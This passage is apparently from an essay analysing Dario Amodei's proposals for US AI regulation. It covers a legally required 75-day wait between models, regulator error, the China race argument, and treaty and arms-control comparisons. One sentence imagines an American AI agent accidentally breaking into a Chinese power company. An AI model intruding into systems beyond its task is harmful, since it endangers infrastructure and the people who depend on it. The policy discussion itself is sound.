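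Like Anthropic's own 14-day wait, a wait required by law would matter most in a runaway process. Suppose research speed is proportional to the capability of the best model researchers may use, and they must wait 75 days before using each new model.

| Time for capability to double without the wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.6 months |
| 1 month | 2.2 months |
| 1 day | 18 days |

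Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from speeding up. The comparison fits these numbers fairly well, but a process that doubles every 18 days would still be far too fast for an eleven-week study like METR's. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

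A company could also divide one large advance into many small ones. If "significantly more capable" meant at least 10% better, ten successive models, each 5% better than the last, would add up to an improvement of 63% without triggering the wait. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each new model with the last one that had waited, not with its immediate predecessor. It would also have to police the exemption that Amodei would probably allow for safety and security work.

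Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap by its Gemini models. A waiting period required by law would apply to Google as well as Anthropic, so neither would fall behind the other by complying.

The fifth principle could slow development even more. In September Amodei had considered a cap on the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. OpenAI's proposal of the same day also relies on thresholds, but Parekh points out that it doesn't specify a government role or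 a means of enforcement.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply. Liability adds to the expected penalty, so a careless company would still risk losing money even if it met the letter of the law. Liability works poorly for the worst cases, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to sue it.

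Amodei's proposals are much stronger than the bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI praised the November essay but predicted that Anthropic would in practice keep opposing strong laws. To test this, he suggested drafting the bill Amodei described and asking Anthropic to support it publicly.

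Congress may soon give Anthropic that opportunity. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but they would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

### Mistakes, incumbents and companies outside the law

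A regulator with the power to stop training runs could stop a safe one by mistake. Suppose 2 of every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch 90% of the dangerous models but also wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, the regulator would block about ten safe ones and two dangerous ones, with a 19% chance of missing at least one dangerous model. Companies would complain about the blocked models, and political pressure would push the regulator towards weaker tests.

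Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his objection that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process, which would let companies contest a decision. That would help against arbitrary decisions, but it would do little if officials followed the process and still misjudged the danger.

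Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the effects of AI, argue that approving models case by case could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a new model might do. Their objection supports a limit that does not depend on judging each model, such as a fixed wait or a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place.

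Like Sacks, other critics accuse Amodei of protecting Anthropic from competition. A detail of Anthropic's lobbying gives the charge some support. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, reprints a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 calculations. The complaint puts today's frontier at about 10^27, so the law would have covered companies using a hundredth of the leaders' computing power. Amodei says the rules Anthropic supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. California's revenue test is one way to ensure this, and Congress could copy it.

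The most important objection for race dynamics is that a law binds only those within its reach. An American company could move some research abroad, though it would have trouble moving its data centres quickly. The United States could also apply its rules to anyone who sells there, as the EU does, but those rules still wouldn't reach a Chinese company that develops AI in China for Chinese customers.

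### The China argument

Governments face roughly the same problem with one another as companies do without laws. Each government can impose binding rules on its own developers, but no higher authority can impose them on governments, and each may fear that its restraint will benefit its rivals.

Trump has argued for developing AI quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites his statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's determination to dismantle regulatory barriers to winning. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has argued for lighter ones because China might catch up.

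Those who hold this view say that slowing AI development in America would not slow it worldwide. Hot Air argues that controlling the pace of frontier development is impossible because China is close behind and will not follow the rules. Chinese companies released new flagship models for anyone to download nearly every month in 2026, and one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. The column also says that no Chinese company would admit Western auditors and that America's advantage in chips is shrinking. On this view, a pause would hand the most powerful technology in history to an authoritarian state without reducing the danger from AI.

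Amodei shares the fear that authoritarian states will build AI first, but he believes the American lead leaves room for caution. One index leaves out unreleased models, so it cannot prove him wrong. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei thinks, and especially doubts that China would push the frontier much further if America stopped.

The effect of a 75-day wait on a company's lead depends on how fast AI is improving itself. Suppose an American company is six months ahead, and a Chinese rival advances as fast as the American company would have without the wait. If capability doubles every year, the rival needs about four years to catch up. If it doubles every month, the rival needs about eleven months. The argument that China would catch up is therefore weak against such a law at close to the present pace and much stronger in a runaway process, which is the case the law is meant for.

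Amodei wants the United States to lengthen its lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, protecting its companies' models from theft, and acting against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. In the Armstrong model, the leader can be more cautious when its lead is longer, but less so when there is more enmity, meaning that the rival minds losing more. If export controls doubled the lead but also caused enough resentment to double enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before.

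China has shown some of that resentment. After Amodei's September essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

### Would China race against a careful America?

If China would race whatever the United States did, an American law could at best preserve the American lead while American companies took more care. But if China sees the situation as an assurance game, the same law could lead China to slow down, as the unbound developer slowed down in the graver version of the two-developer game.

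*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, so its officials evidently recognise the danger. But two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several leading Chinese institutions published a five-stage plan for achieving recursive self-improvement. American officials could reasonably take the plan as a reason to hurry, even though it is a research paper rather than government policy and American companies have published similar ambitions. Chinese officials could react in the same way to Trump's statements about winning.

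*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes three dangers in a race between the two countries. The United States might lose. Fear of a sudden shift in power might start a war, especially if one side thought that AI could soon find the other's submarines or stop its missiles. And both countries might lose control of the AI they build. The danger of war is largely absent from a race between companies, and it makes racing much less attractive even if the United States would win. It also gives each government a reason to tell the other what it is doing, because a state that overestimates its rival's progress may be tempted to strike first.

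After Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The plan included a channel for AI incidents, and the next exchange was due by November. In his essay at the end of that month, Amodei praised the White House for the incident hotline and for encouraging further cooperation, but he mentioned no agreement on pace. He had good reason to welcome such an agreement publicly if he knew of one.

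A hotline can still help. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But a state can report accidents promptly and keep racing, and a hotline gives neither side a way to check the other's training runs.

### Treaty proposals

Proposals for a treaty usually start with controls on AI chips. States would register large collections of these chips, forbid training runs above a set size, and let inspectors check data centres. The most ambitious proposals would delay superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. Their supporters accept that this would hurt the industry and the financial markets, but think a race would be worse.

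A treaty also needs a way to deal with countries that refuse to join. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether each country regulates its AI developers properly. Members could then refuse to buy products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, or refuse to sell those countries chips. This changes the payoffs in the same way as a fine. If a country gains 4 by staying outside but loses 5 in trade, it does better to join. The threat would be much less convincing against China or the United States, because cutting off trade with either would also hurt the members that did so.

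### What arms control needed

The superpowers limited their nuclear weapons with no higher authority to enforce the agreements. Each could resume building weapons if the other cheated, which is the same kind of threat as the grim trigger that sustained pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The threat worked best where each side could detect a breach in time to respond.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both soon added more. An AI treaty that limited only the size of training runs could similarly push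 states to compete over better methods.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature the same year, shows what can happen without inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. It could hide the work partly because a laboratory studying a disease to make a vaccine looks much like one studying it to make a weapon. AI resembles biology more than missiles in this respect, because a developer can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next.

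| What helped limit nuclear missiles | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Satellites could count launchers | Partly. They can find large data centres but cannot see what the chips compute |
| Cheating took years, because silos take a long time to build | No. Anthropic has been finishing a new model every one to two months |
| A few hidden missiles hardly mattered among more than a thousand | Perhaps not. A small secret lead could grow if AI speeds up its own development |
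| Long-range missiles have no ordinary civilian use | No |
| Governments owned the weapons | No. Private companies own most frontier models |
| Two countries had most of the weapons | Mostly. American and Chinese companies lead |

Inspection creates a further difficulty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argued that rivals often fail to limit arms because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance also reveals secrets that the other side could exploit. An inspector who could read a company's training code might take home the methods behind its lead. The difficulty would be much smaller if engineers could build chips that neither side could tamper with and that reported only the size of a training run.

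A treaty could track the most advanced AI chips from the factory, because only a handful of companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Export controls may weaken this advantage over time, since they give China a strong reason to build a separate supply that outsiders cannot count. So a government that wants both a lead now and a treaty later has to weigh one against the other.

Being ahead can also make agreement harder. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international system of control was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, wanted the American ones destroyed first, and the plan failed. An agreement to freeze AI at today's level would leave China permanently behind, while one that let China catch up would require the United States to give up the lead that Trump has promised to keep. The superpowers did not freeze their numbers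 of missile launchers until 27 years after the first atomic bomb, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. People who expect AI to build its own successors soon do not think governments have that long to reach an agreement.

A treaty would also depend on domestic laws that Congress has yet to pass. The United States cannot credibly promise China that American companies will stay below a limit if the government has no right to inspect them or stop their training runs. A law that placed evaluators inside the companies and let the government block training would give the United States something to offer in a negotiation, even if the law took effect before China had agreed to anything.
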